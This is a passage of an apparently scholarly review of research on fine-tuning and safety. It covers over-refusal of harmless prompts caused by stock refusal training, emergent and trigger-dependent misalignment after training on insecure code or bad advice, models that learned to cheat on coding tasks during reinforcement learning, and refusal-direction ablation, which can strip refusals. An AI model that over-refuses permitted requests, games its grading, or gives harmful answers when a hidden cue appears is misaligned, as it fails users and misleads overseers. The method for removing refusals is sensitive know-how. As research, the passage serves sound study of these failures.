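Even an opening that isn't a refusal can make the model answer fewer safe prompts. Putting "Thank you for asking!" before each reason lowered the share it answered from 71% to 44%. In the training data, this phrase appeared only in answers to safety examples, so it may have worked as a label for a risky request. Adding it to the Alpaca answers too would have tested that. On Qwen2.5-7B, the phrase lowered the share less, from 65% to 54%, while the actual refusal sentence lowered it to 37%.

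Varying the refusal sentence reduced refusals of safe prompts in some models. With 15 different wordings, Llama answered 55% of the safe prompts, up from 39%, and Mistral answered 63%, up from 49%. Gemma-2-9B didn't improve, and Mistral's attack success rate on AdvBench rose from 1% to 10%.

The length of the answers does not explain this. When the researchers cut each reason to its first sentence, about the length of a refusal sentence, Llama still answered 74% of the safe prompts.

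These results fit earlier evidence that safety training mainly affects the first few words. *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* (2024) reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct used refusal words in 480 of its 800 answers to attack prompts, and in 478 of those they appeared within the first five tokens. It argues that the request alone may not give a model enough information to decide that early. The argument is about harmful requests that models fail to refuse, but it applies equally to harmless ones. A model that has to choose between "I'm sorry" and an answer at the first token has not yet written anything about what the user wants, and a word like "kill" in the request may determine which it chooses.

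#### Refusals tied to single words

Another experiment in *Refuse without Refusal* tested whether single words can have this effect. The researchers trained a separate model for each of the words "drug", "kill", "money", "steal" and "shoot". They used the same 256 harmful requests and the same reasons for all five, but the refusal sentence appeared only with the roughly 51 requests that contained that model's word. They then tested every model on 50 harmless requests for each word.

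On Llama, the model whose refusal sentences were paired with "shoot" answered 72% of the harmless requests containing that word, while the other four answered between 88% and 90%. The gap was smaller for "money", where the matching model answered 36% of the harmless requests and the other four answered 42%. A model trained on reasons alone answered 60% of them, so some of the damage spread beyond the chosen word. Averaged over the five words, a model's answer rate on harmless requests containing its own word was 11.1 percentage points below that of the other four models on Llama and 14.5 points below on Mistral (author's calculation).

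This is some of the most direct evidence that refusals can depend on surface cues. The harmful requests were the same in every run, so a different understanding of harm can't explain why the refusals changed with the chosen word.

#### What replaying reasons might do

Llama answered 80% of the safe XSTest prompts after training on reasons that named the requested action, and 66% after training on reasons that referred only to "this kind of behavior". The attack success rate on MaliciousInstruct was slightly higher with the specific reasons, at 5% compared with 2%.

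A similar pattern appeared without any training. Given a few example answers in its prompt, the base Llama model answered 81% of the safe prompts when the examples gave reasons, 58% when they used refusal sentences and 52% when they had both. The formula for training steps can't explain this, because the weights never changed. Models seem to pick up the link between risky wording and a stock opening from examples in the prompt too.

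These findings make reasons a promising choice for a replay buffer. Wang and colleagues did not check whether their reasoned refusals caused over-refusal, and the findings partly answer that question, though Wang's refusals deliberated step by step and the reasons in *Refuse without Refusal* were short explanations. *Refuse without Refusal* also tested only base models. A chat model may have learned stock refusals long before the replay, and replaying reasons might weaken that habit or leave it in place.

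### Harmless versions of the harmful examples

If refusals spread to whatever resembles the safety examples, the harmless training data should resemble those examples too. Xue and colleagues tested this by replacing about 22,000 Alpaca examples with 248 "refusal triggers", their term for harmless rewrites of harmful training requests, each paired with a helpful answer. In the table, the starting model is the version of Llama 3 with its refusals removed, and Koala is a collection of everyday chat prompts.

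| Test | Starting model | Alpaca, about 22,000 | Matched rewrites, 248 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koala over-refusal | 5.00% | 57.22% | 21.11% |
| JailbreakBench over-refusal | 10.00% | 96.00% | 56.00% |
| GSM8K over-refusal | 0.00% | 95.75% | 0.99% |
| OR-Bench-hard over-refusal | 16.83% | 99.85% | 59.21% |
| SorryBench ASR | 85.71% | 1.36% | 7.95% |
| HEx-PHI ASR | 84.55% | 0.00% | 2.12% |

The small matched set worked far better than the large ordinary one, but it led to a few more harmful answers and did not solve the problem. The paper says that over-refusal fell below the starting level, but its results for this kind of training show that it stayed above that level on nearly every test. The study also counted refusals by looking for stock phrases, a method that Chao and colleagues found unreliable.

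The rewrites appear to have worked because they closely matched the harmful originals. When Xue and colleagues replaced them with less similar versions, Koala over-refusal rose from 21.11% to 54.56% and then to 60.34%, about as high as with Alpaca, while ASR on SorryBench fell from 7.95% to about 4%. They also compared internal activations in a Llama 2 model and found that the everyday prompts it refused were closer to the refusal triggers than those it answered were. This comparison shows only a correlation, but the results with different training data support the same explanation.

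A lack of matching may also explain why lookalikes helped so little when Lu, Xu and colleagues added them to the training data. The lookalikes came from XSTest and the harmful requests from a different collection, so the two sets were not matched in wording. The lookalikes also made up a very small share of the mixture. Either difference could be responsible, and varying the match and the share separately would be more informative than comparing whole methods again.

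The obvious step for replay would be to pair each harmful request in the buffer with a harmless one that keeps most of its wording, instead of with the jailbreak-style harmless prompts that Ruellan and Benavides-Prado used.

### Over-refusal without refusals in the training data

An older study appears to contradict the idea that refusal sentences cause over-refusal. Lu, Sinha and Varakantham (2024), in *Semantic Loss Guided Data Efficient Supervised Fine Tuning for Safe Responses*, made base models safer without showing them a single refusal. They mixed Alpaca instructions with harmful requests and harmful answers, then trained the models to move away from those answers. The simpler of their two methods minimizes

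$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log\big(1 - Q_\theta(y_i \mid p_i)\big)$$

where $Q_\theta(y_i \mid p_i)$ is the probability that the model gives harmful answer $y_i$ to request $p_i$. The loss is lowest when that probability is zero. The other method also pushes the model away from words with similar meanings.

Both methods made the models safer but also made them refuse more of XSTest's safe prompts as training continued. The researchers compared them with the approach of Bianchi and colleagues, using the same requests paired with safe answers. When they plotted over-refusal against safety at different stages of training, the points for all three methods lay along the same curve. They concluded that refusals in the training data do not cause over-refusal, and that the training method has little effect on the trade-off.

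The experiment shows that over-refusal can arise without refusal examples. Because it didn't compare different kinds of safe answer, it doesn't rule out that refusal examples also have an effect. Training on a stock sentence and training away from harmful answers could both lead to over-refusal, through different mechanisms.

The similarity account suggests how refusals spread to harmless requests. A harmful answer often begins like any helpful answer, for example with "Here are some steps". Training that makes this opening less likely after a harmful request will also make it less likely after a similar harmless one. Training on a stock refusal has the same result because it makes the refusal's opening more likely after similar requests. Both kinds of training apply the same change to many requests. Refusals that give a specific reason provide a different target for each request, so less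 of the change should carry over.

Yuxiao Lu is the first author of both this study and *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, and the later paper is consistent with this reading. It attributes over-refusal to similarity between prompts and reduces it without changing the safety data.

The stronger claim, that every method lies on one curve, is harder to defend. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Llama models trained on reasons had an average ASR of 20% on the four harder tests and answered 71% of the safe XSTest prompts. Those trained on complete refusals had nearly the same ASR, 21%, but answered only 39% of the safe prompts. Separating the activations first also reduced over-refusal at a similar level of safety. These models would not fit on a single curve. The three methods in the 2024 study probably fit on one because none of them did much to help the model tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

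The studies are harder to compare because Lu, Sinha and Varakantham followed their models through training, while *Refuse without Refusal* reports results only after ten passes through the data. Models trained on reasons might look less different earlier in training. Measuring both rates at regular intervals during training with reasons, stock refusals and the penalty on harmful answers would settle this.

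The 2024 study also tried to reduce over-refusal by training on harmless lookalikes. The researchers generated 3,335 of them from words in their harmful requests and added them to the training data with helpful answers. LLaMA 7B ended up less safe than it did without the lookalikes, and when the researchers increased the penalty on harmful answers, it began to reply in languages other than English. They suggest that training on text written by another model damaged LLaMA's language ability.

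That can't be the whole explanation, since *WildTeaming at Scale* also used machine-written lookalikes and greatly reduced over-refusal without much loss of safety. A more likely problem is that the lookalikes raised the probability of helpful openings while the penalty lowered it, and no example showed the model what to say to a harmful request instead. If so, harmless lookalikes work best alongside harmful requests paired with written safe answers, and a replay buffer normally contains such pairs.

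## Good conduct in ordinary chat after training on insecure code

A developer can rehearse general good conduct, such as honest answers and sensible advice, instead of refusals. Researchers have tested this kind of rehearsal mainly against emergent misalignment, which is broad bad behavior that appears after training on a narrow set of bad examples. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code.

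The standard test consists of eight open-ended questions, such as "How do I make a quick buck?" A second model grades each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores above 50 for coherence but below 30 for alignment.

Preserving good conduct through rehearsal is harder when the new data are insecure code than when the new task is harmless, because training on insecure code directly reinforces bad behavior. The standard questions also closely resemble the rehearsed chats, so a model that answers them well may still behave badly on prompts that resemble the insecure code data.

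### Good chat mixed with insecure code

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code mixed, in varying shares, with ordinary conversations in which GPT-4.1 had written helpful, harmless answers. They then asked the standard questions with and without a code template, a system prompt (a standing instruction) that told the model to write its answer inside a Python string. The table also includes a repair experiment, in which training on good chat followed training on insecure code.

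| Training | Model | Misaligned, standard questions | Misaligned, code template |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% good chat | GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| | GPT-4.1 | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% insecure code, 10% good chat | GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| | GPT-4.1 | below 2.1% | 43.3% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 good chats | GPT-4o | near 0% | 0.41% |

With a small share of good chat in the training data, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But raising that share from 10% to 80% lowered misalignment under the template by only 2.7 points. Before this training, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers under the template, so the mixture did not preserve its original behavior there.

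Dubiński and colleagues call this conditional misalignment, meaning that the bad behavior appears only when a prompt resembles the bad training data. Misalignment also rose without the exact template when they put the question into the code of a web application, and rose more moderately when they added that the user was a Python programmer. They found the same pattern in DeepSeek-V3.1, both with insecure code and with bad security advice. For the security advice, the trigger was a request to explain the answer to a complete beginner.

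A model may fit the bad examples by behaving worse everywhere or only in contexts like those examples. Mixing in good chat counteracts the first change much more than the second. The context-specific change was present even without this mixing. Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code, and it gave misaligned answers 20% of the time normally and 65% of the time with coding cues. Similarly, harmless fine-tuning weakens refusal most when requests are in the format of the new task.

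A difference in format can't be the whole explanation, though. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues used recipes for both the good and the bad examples. The fish and seafood recipes contained something poisonous, and the rest were safe. When 20% of the recipes were poisonous, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, and its TruthfulQA score matched the original model's. But it gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to a user bored on a fishing trip, and 4.3% of the time to one who wanted to make money quickly in the maritime industry.

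The paper's main text reports no misaligned answers to the standard questions at any mixing level, but its appendix shows some from GPT-4.1 even with 10% poisonous recipes.

None of the safe recipes contained fish, so they included no examples of good conduct in the context where the model had learned to misbehave. Adding safe fish recipes would have tested whether this gap was the cause.

### Good chat after the insecure code

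Repair worked much better than mixing. Dubiński and colleagues first fine-tuned the models on insecure code alone, then on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 good chats. After 10,000 chats, GPT-4o's misalignment under the code template fell to 0.41%, or about 10 of the 2,400 sampled answers (author's calculation), mainly on two of the eight questions. The repair therefore removed nearly all of the triggered behavior as well as the behavior seen on the standard questions.

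The remaining misalignment was small but consistent with the other results. After the same repair, GPT-4.1 gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions but still gave some under the template. DeepSeek-V3.1 also gave some under the template, even after about 43,000 good chats. The pattern was the same when the good chats used Alpaca prompts.

Surprisingly, the repair did much better even though it used fewer good examples for each bad one. It used fewer than two good chats per insecure example, compared with four in the mixture that left GPT-4o at 22.3% (author's calculation). This may be because the insecure examples in a mixture keep reinforcing the link between code and bad behavior, while nothing reinforces it during a later repair. The mixture is more similar to safety replay than the repair is.

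Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) had reported an even quicker repair in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They took a GPT-4o model that was misaligned after training on insecure code and trained it for 35 steps on about 120 examples of secure code. Afterwards, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned, which amounted to a single ambiguous case. Training on correct health advice instead left 0.5% misaligned.

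This doesn't contradict the later results, because the 44 test prompts covered subjects such as health, opinions and power, not code. Wang and colleagues also found that some bad behaviors on a broader set of tests had not returned to their original level after 180 steps. The model repaired with health advice was also more likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with secure code. The researchers suggest that examples from the original domain may undo more of the training, while those from another domain mainly stop the bad behavior from spreading.

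*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) gives another reason for caution about quick repairs. In its experiments, a few good examples seemed to remove misalignment almost immediately, but a difference in answer length largely explained the effect. After the researchers evened out the lengths, the models could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and repair. It is unknown whether answer length also affected the GPT-4o repair.

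### Good examples that include the bad context

Rehearsal usually aims at selective generalization, in which a model learns the new task without changing its conduct elsewhere. In *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) compared several ways to achieve this while fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on insecure code or on bad legal, medical or security advice. One method, interleaving, inserts good examples at regular intervals among the new ones. Here the good examples were harmless requests with helpful answers, equal in number to 5% of the bad data. The researchers measured the share of misaligned answers to general questions.

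| Protection | Code | Legal | Medical | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.01% | 25.29% | 19.75% | 26.25% |
| Random good examples | 0.58% | 2.33% | 4.42% | 1.38% |
| Selected good examples | 0.30% | 0.79% | 1.48% | 1.26% |
| KL penalty | 0.38% | 2.21% | 1.58% | 2.04% |

The selection method looks for good answers that an aligned model is likely to give and misaligned models are not. Each example's score is

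$$s = \frac{\bar{L}_{\text{mis}} - L_{\text{al}}}{L_{\text{al}} + \varepsilon}$$

where $L_{\text{al}}$ is the aligned model's average loss per token on the answer, $\bar{L}_{\text{mis}}$ is the average for several misaligned models, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that stops very low losses from dominating. Many of the highest-scoring examples were refusals. Kaczér and colleagues removed these because they made the model's answers to general questions less coherent, so refusals were not what made this method work.

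The KL penalty keeps the model's next-token probabilities close to the starting model's while it trains on the new data. It limited misalignment about as well as interleaving but interfered with learning. The model was supposed to learn to give bad answers to legal questions, but the share of bad answers fell from 22.73% to 8.73%. The penalty also stopped the model from learning algebra problems in which the operators had swapped meanings. Interleaving had neither problem. Logit distillation on a replay buffer may avoid these problems too, because it matches the model's old logits only on the buffer. Each figure comes from a single run, so small differences between the methods mean little.

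All these tests used questions without cues from the bad data. In *ContextLift*, Mai and Kaczér (2026) added such cues. They again trained Qwen2.5-7B on bad advice, this time with good examples equal to 20% of the bad data. They then put a sentence about the user's situation before each standard question. For example, the user might mention changing all the company's administrator passwords before asking how to make a quick buck.

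Without the cue sentences, the good examples reduced misalignment from 34–38% to 1.9–5.6%. The table shows the results with the cue sentences.

| Good examples added | Security | Legal | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.4% | 69.5% | 75.3% |
| Ordinary | 18.9% | 41.9% | 58.2% |
| Half of them, each used twice | 22.1% | 39.8% | 59.1% |
| Half of them, plus copies with an everyday situation | 6.0% | 15.3% | 22.3% |
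| Half of them, plus copies with a situation from the bad data | 2.6% | 6.1% | 12.8% |

The total number of good examples was the same in the last four rows. Repeating examples didn't help, but adding a sentence about the user's situation helped a lot. Mai and Kaczér explain that in an ordinary mixture, a security context appears only with bad answers, so the model's behavior can come to depend on the context. The altered copies break this association by pairing the same kind of context with good answers. Eiras and colleagues' matched safety examples probably worked for the same reason.

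The test cues and the lifted sentences came from the same subject areas, which may exaggerate the benefit in the last row. The everyday sentences had no such connection, so their result is better evidence of a general effect. The model still gave bad advice in response to more than 90% of direct questions about the subjects it was trained on. In some of the remaining misaligned answers, it also gave bad advice about the health or legal problem in the cue instead of answering the question. The study used only one model and one judge.

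Adding good examples without the cue can make triggered behavior worse. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on answers that exploited the grading criteria of low-stakes tasks, with a system prompt stating that the model's only goal was to pass the grading script. This is inoculation prompting, which asks for the unwanted behavior during training so that the model won't show it without the request. After training on these examples alone, 6.7% of the model's answers were misaligned under that prompt, about the same as before training. When the researchers replaced 80% of the examples with the model's own good answers under a normal prompt, the figure rose to 15.7%. Misalignment under the normal prompt stayed the same.

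Their explanation is a simple regression model. Suppose the strength of the bad behavior is

$$b = w_1 \cdot \text{task} + w_2 \cdot \text{trigger}$$

where "task" and "trigger" are 1 when present and 0 when absent. In the bad examples both are always 1, so the data can't show which one matters, and training tends to attribute the behavior to the task. General test questions don't involve the task, so little bad behavior appears. The good examples involve the task without the trigger or the bad behavior. They push $w_1$ towards zero, which leaves the trigger to account for the bad examples, and the trigger then brings out bad behavior on any subject.

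Clarke and colleagues found the strongest effect when the good examples closely matched the bad ones except for the trigger. Unrelated instruction data alone did not produce the effect, so a replay buffer of general chat is less likely to cause this problem than one that resembles the new task. Matching the task seems to help when the good examples include the context linked to bad behavior, but it can backfire when they omit that context.

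### From chat to agent tasks

Many models now work as agents, carrying out multi-step tasks with tools such as a file editor or a web browser. A replay buffer of chats might have little effect on how they behave as agents.

The best-known evidence comes from a 2025 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues, which Dubiński and colleagues summarize. The models had learned to cheat on coding tasks during reinforcement learning and had become more broadly misaligned. They then received safety training on chat-like prompts through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that people prefer.

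Misalignment fell to zero in chat-like tests, but in agent tests the misalignment rate was still up to 70% of its previous level.

RLHF is a different method from supervised replay, but this result is a serious reason not to rely on a replay buffer of chats alone. The remaining misalignment could come from a general gap between chat and agent work. It could also come from the same kind of trigger as the code template, since the agent tests may resemble the coding tasks on which the models learned to cheat. Testing the models as agents on something unrelated to programming, such as planning a trip, would help separate the two explanations.

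*Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) argues that there is good reason to expect a general gap between how models behave in conversation and how they behave as agents. An agent runs inside a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and lets it act, and good behavior learned in conversation may not carry over to that setting. The paper notes that the size of the gap remains unclear for current training methods.

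Adding a few agent tasks to the buffer may not be enough either. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) compared models trained to imitate a safe teacher with models trained to imitate one that ignored safety. Both behaviors were about equally easy to learn on the training tasks, but safe behavior was much harder to carry over to new tasks. The paper attributes this partly to the complicated relationship between a task and the safe way to do it. For example, deleting old files may be the purpose of one task but do serious damage in another.

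### The value of a clean standard test

If none of a model's 2,400 answers to the eight standard questions is misaligned, its true rate of misaligned answers to those questions is probably below about 0.13% (author's calculation, with 95% confidence). This is useful evidence that rehearsal has protected ordinary conversation, which is how many people will use the model. But it doesn't rule out a higher rate on other prompts, as the code template showed.

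The test is also informative only if the same training without good examples would have caused misalignment, which is not guaranteed. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) reproduced emergent misalignment in GPT-4o but found it far from universal among 12 open models. In Mai and Kaczér's experiments, insecure code had little effect on Qwen2.5-7B even without protection, so finding no misalignment in that model would have been weak evidence that rehearsal works.

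The length of the test prompts also matters. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* (ICML 2026) examines why studies disagree about interleaving. Much of the disagreement came from the short prompts in the standard test, and no single property of the good examples explained it. Longer prompts substantially changed the measured misalignment in Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion weights. The choice of good examples still mattered, because rewriting them to produce a particular pattern of internal activations substantially reduced misalignment in both models.

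A cue also makes the prompt longer, so length might explain the results of the experiments with cues. As a control, Mai and Kaczér put a sentence on an everyday subject before each question. The models trained with ordinary good examples then gave misaligned answers 1.1% of the time after bad security advice, compared with 18.9% with security cues, and 1.7% after bad legal advice, compared with 41.9% with legal cues. So length can't explain most of the difference. After bad medical advice, the rate with everyday sentences was 11.7%, so length or some other effect of an added sentence may have contributed there.

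*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) found that models with similar overall misalignment rates can misbehave in very different ways, and that a model with a low overall rate can still show large shifts in individual behaviors.

A better test would add cues from the fine-tuning data, but some triggers are hard to guess. In one experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give answers that matched Hitler's biography when the system prompt was about adopting an unexpected character. Afterwards, even the instruction "Never adopt any unexpected characters" often made the model identify itself as Hitler.

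Developers who use replay have the new training data, so they can add its formats, topics and typical situations to the standard questions. They can then compare the model's answers with those of the starting model and of a model trained without the good examples. Repeating the test with everyday sentences of the same length in place of these cues would show how much of any difference comes from the cues. If the model will work as an agent, the comparison needs to include agent tasks too.

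## What replay changes inside the model

Tests of a model's answers cover only the prompts someone thought to try. Researchers can also examine the model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer while processing a prompt. Activations might show whether replay restored the starting model's way of refusing or produced a different one.

### Finding and removing a refusal direction

At each layer, a model represents every token as a list of several thousand numbers, which we can treat as a point in a space with that many dimensions. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests through a chat model and averaged each group's activations at one layer and one token position. Subtracting one average from the other gives the refusal direction:

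$$r = \bar{x}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{x}_{\text{harmless}}, \qquad \hat{r} = \frac{r}{\lVert r \rVert}$$

Here $x$ is an activation instead of a request. The length of $r$ measures how far apart the two averages lie, and $\hat{r}$ is the same direction scaled to length 1. To compare two models, researchers take the cosine of the angle between their directions. The cosine is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. Two random directions in a space this large are almost always nearly at right angles.

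Directional ablation removes the direction from an activation:

$$x' = x - \hat{r}\hat{r}^\top x$$

The product $\hat{r}^\top x$ is how far the activation extends along the direction, and the formula subtracts that part. Arditi and colleagues applied it at every layer and every token.

They calculated a candidate direction at each layer for each formatting token after the instruction, then kept the one that worked best on separate requests. It had to stop refusals when removed and cause them when added, with little change to other behavior. They found such a direction in each of 13 chat models with up to 72 billion weights. When they added it to the activations of a Gemma model, the model declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying yoga could be dangerous.

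An invented example with two numbers per activation shows the steps. Harmful requests average (5, 2) and harmless ones (1, −1), so the difference is $r$ = (4, 3), which has length 5, and $\hat{r}$ = (0.8, 0.6). Suppose later layers trigger a refusal whenever the two numbers add up to more than 3. A harmful request at (6, 2) has a sum of 8, so the model refuses it. Its component along $\hat{r}$ is 0.8 × 6 + 0.6 × 2 = 6. Ablation subtracts 6 × (0.8, 0.6) = (4.8, 3.6) and leaves (1.2, −1.6). The sum is now −0.4, so the model answers.

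Now suppose that fine-tuning moves the averages to (3, 5) and (2, −2). The new direction is (1, 7), and its length is about 7.07. Its cosine with the old direction is (4 × 1 + 3 × 7) / (5 × 7.07) ≈ 0.71, so the angle between them is about 45°.

### The refusal direction after replay

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado made these measurements on their fine-tuned Mistral and Llama models. They used 112 harmful requests from OR-Bench's toxic set and 112 harmless ones from XSTest's safe prompts. They used layer 16 for Mistral and layer 12 for Llama throughout. They then removed each model's own direction while the model answered 60 other toxic prompts from OR-Bench. The figures for fine-tuned models are averages over three task orders.

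| Model | Training | Cosine to starting direction | Length of $r$ | Refusal rate before ablation | Share of refusals removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Starting model | 1.000 | 2.89 | 72% | 42% |
| | No replay | 0.737 | 2.08 | 15% | −29% |
| | Supervised replay | 0.718 | 2.44 | 99% | 19% |
| | Logit distillation | 0.976 | 2.92 | 70% | 32% |
| | Both | 0.960 | 2.85 | 94% | 30% |
| Llama-3-8B | Starting model | 1.000 | 2.77 | 97% | 69% |
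| | No replay | 0.891 | 2.43 | 64% | 65% |
| | Supervised replay | 0.827 | 2.51 | 100% | 6% |
| | Logit distillation | 0.995 | 2.79 | 98% | 71% |
| | Both | 0.992 | 2.76 | 95% | 54% |

The negative figure means that the model refused slightly more often after ablation. The difference is only two or three prompts, because this model refused just nine of the 60 before ablation (author's calculation).

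On Mistral, distillation kept the direction within about 13° of where it started, while supervised replay let it rotate by 44°. But the model with supervised replay refused far more harmful requests. Training without replay rotated the direction almost as much, by 43°, and nearly eliminated refusals. So the size of the rotation is a poor indicator of how safe a model is.

The cosines also don't show which way the direction moved. Supervised replay and training without replay could have rotated it in quite different ways, or in the same way because both taught the model the same three tasks. The cosine between those two models' directions would help show how much of the rotation came from the tasks and how much from the refusals.

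The ablation results differ most on Llama. Removing the direction eliminated about 42 of 59 refusals after distillation but only four of 60 after supervised replay (author's calculation). Even with 60 prompts, a difference this large is very unlikely to be chance, and it held across three random seeds. It also appeared early. After the first task, ablation removed only 3% of refusals in the model with supervised replay. On Gemma-2-9B, which the researchers tested in one task order, ablation removed 59% of refusals after distillation and 15% after supervised replay.

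On Mistral, the difference is smaller in counts than in percentages. Ablation removed about 13 of 42 refusals after distillation and 11 of 59 after supervised replay. The direction therefore accounted for a similar number of refusals in both models, and supervised replay added others that did not depend on it.

### Whether supervised replay builds a new route to refusal

The Llama results suggest that supervised replay builds a new route to refusal instead of restoring the old one. After supervised replay, the model refused every test prompt, and it still refused nearly all of them when its refusal direction was removed. Distillation, by contrast, left both the direction and the model's dependence on it almost unchanged.

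Ruellan and Benavides-Prado caution that the result doesn't establish that refusal now uses several directions, because refusal could instead depend on a different direction or layer. They tested one layer per model on 60 prompts from a single dataset, with an automatic judge. They recommend repeating the test at other layers and removing several directions at once to distinguish these possibilities.

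The old route could even be intact. In the two-dimensional example, fine-tuning changed the direction to (1, 7). Removing that direction from the request at (6, 2) leaves (5.6, −0.8). The sum is 4.8, so the model still refuses under the same rule as before. Ablation fails here because the difference between the averages no longer matches the direction that the later layers use. This is probably not the whole explanation for Llama. Its direction rotated by 34° with supervised replay, but it also rotated by 27° without replay, and in that case ablation still removed 65% of refusals. A simple check would be to remove the starting model's direction from the replayed model.

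Another possibility is that refusal became the default. Suppose supervised replay lowers the threshold in the example from 3 to −1. Removing the original direction still reduces the sum to −0.4, but that is now enough for a refusal. The model refuses on less evidence, without any new way to detect harm, so it would also refuse the average harmless request, whose sum is 0. This general caution fits the higher over-refusal rates after supervised replay. But the real Llama still answered most of XSTest's safe prompts, so its default can't be as extreme as in the example.

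The best way to tell whether the model has a new route to refusal or just a lower threshold for it would be to remove the refusal direction and then ask harmless questions. If the model refuses these too, it no longer distinguishes them from harmful requests and is refusing by default. If it answers them but still refuses harmful requests, some other signal must be distinguishing the two. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado ablated the direction only on harmful prompts, so their results can't show which explanation is right.

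The choice of harmless prompts may also have weakened the measured direction. The models with supervised replay refused about a quarter of XSTest's safe prompts, which were supposed to represent compliance. Whatever causes refusal was therefore partly present in both averages, so subtracting one from the other canceled some of it. Using ordinary instructions as the harmless group, as Arditi and colleagues did, would reduce this problem.

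Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also measured activations at different token positions in the two models. On Llama, they used the marker that closes the user's turn, just after the instruction, and on Mistral, they used the last token of the whole prompt. Zhao and colleagues found a signal of harm near the first position and a separate signal of refusal near the second. The Llama direction may therefore contain more of the harm signal, and the Mistral direction more of the refusal signal. If so, the 6% could mean that Llama's refusals had come to depend less on that harm signal.

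#### Different ways to begin a refusal

The refusals in the buffer could also explain the result. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, studied why ablation works so well on a one-billion-weight OLMo 2 model. The explanation starts from the first tokens of the refusals used in training. Labunets measures their variety with the stable rank, which for any matrix $M$ with singular values $\sigma_i$ is

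$$\mathrm{sr}(M) = \frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\max_i \sigma_i^2}$$

The stable rank is 1 when everything lies along one direction, and it rises as the strength spreads over more directions. For a table that records which token opens each refusal, it equals 1 divided by the share of refusals that open with the most common token. It is therefore 1 if every refusal opens with the same token, and 4 if four tokens each open a quarter of the refusals.

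Training on one repeated opening shifts the activations in similar directions, so a single ablation can undo much of the effect. Labunets found that more varied openings were associated with more varied changes in the activations and with refusals that were harder to remove. The refusal gradients behind the one-example repair were also concentrated in a few directions, which is consistent with this explanation.

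Supervised replay trained Llama on GPT-3.5's refusals, which may have taught it new ways to begin a refusal, while distillation preserved its old ones. Removing one direction might block some openings but not others, without any change in how the model recognizes harm. This is speculative, since Labunets studied only one small model. But Ruellan and Benavides-Prado have released their models' answers, so anyone could check how varied the openings are.

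### One refusal direction or several

Later work suggests that not every chat model has exactly one refusal direction, which makes the ablation results harder to interpret.

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions by optimization instead of subtracting averages. They looked for a direction that makes the model answer harmful requests when removed and refuse harmless ones when added, with the further condition that removing it leaves answers to harmless requests unchanged. They found cones of refusal directions, meaning sets in which any combination with positive weights also controls refusal. Two directions at right angles can still affect each other, because removing one at an early layer changes how strongly the other appears later. Even under a stricter test that accounts for this, they found several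 independent directions.

Supervised replay might therefore have strengthened a route that the starting model already had, rather than built a new one. Running the same search on the replayed Llama would be more informative than computing another difference of averages, which can miss a direction that an optimizer would find.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared directions from 11 sets of prompts, ranging from hate speech to questions too incomplete to answer. On Gemma-2-9B, the cosines between the directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6. But adding almost any of them had much the same effect, making the model refuse harmful and harmless requests alike. The choice of direction mainly affected the style of the refusal, for example whether the model warned about safety or said that it has no body.

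In an ablation directly relevant to the 6% figure, they removed each direction from three models and counted how many previously refused requests the models then answered.

| Direction removed | Qwen-7B | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest from a single prompt set | 0.9% | 14.1% | 0.0% |
| Strongest from a single prompt set | 73.5% | 39.1% | 14.1% |
| From a mixture of all 11 sets | 87.1% | 69.5% | 81.1% |

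Changing only the prompts moved the result from 14.1% to 69.5% on an unchanged Llama-3-8B. A low figure can therefore occur because the researchers removed a poor estimate of the direction, even if refusal still depends on that direction.

This can't fully explain what happened after supervised replay. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado used the same prompts for every model, and those prompts worked well on the starting Llama, so training must have changed something. Removing a direction derived from a broader mixture of prompts would show whether the replayed model still relies on the core that Joad and colleagues found.

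*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) also gives a sense of scale for the cosines. It compares refusing because a request is unsafe with refusing because the model lacks the knowledge to answer. In six models, the cosine between the two directions peaked at 0.70 to 0.79. Supervised replay therefore moved Mistral's direction about as far as these two kinds of refusal are from each other within one model. That is a substantial change, but the old and new directions still have much in common. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different prompts and layers.

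Other kinds of safety training also change refusal directions. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado cite Lan and colleagues (2026), *Dynamic Adversarial Fine-Tuning Reorganizes Refusal Geometry*, which tracked behavior and refusal directions together during training against attacks. If safety training in general can reorganize refusal, a rotated direction after replay is not a sign of damage.

### Methods that hold the direction fixed

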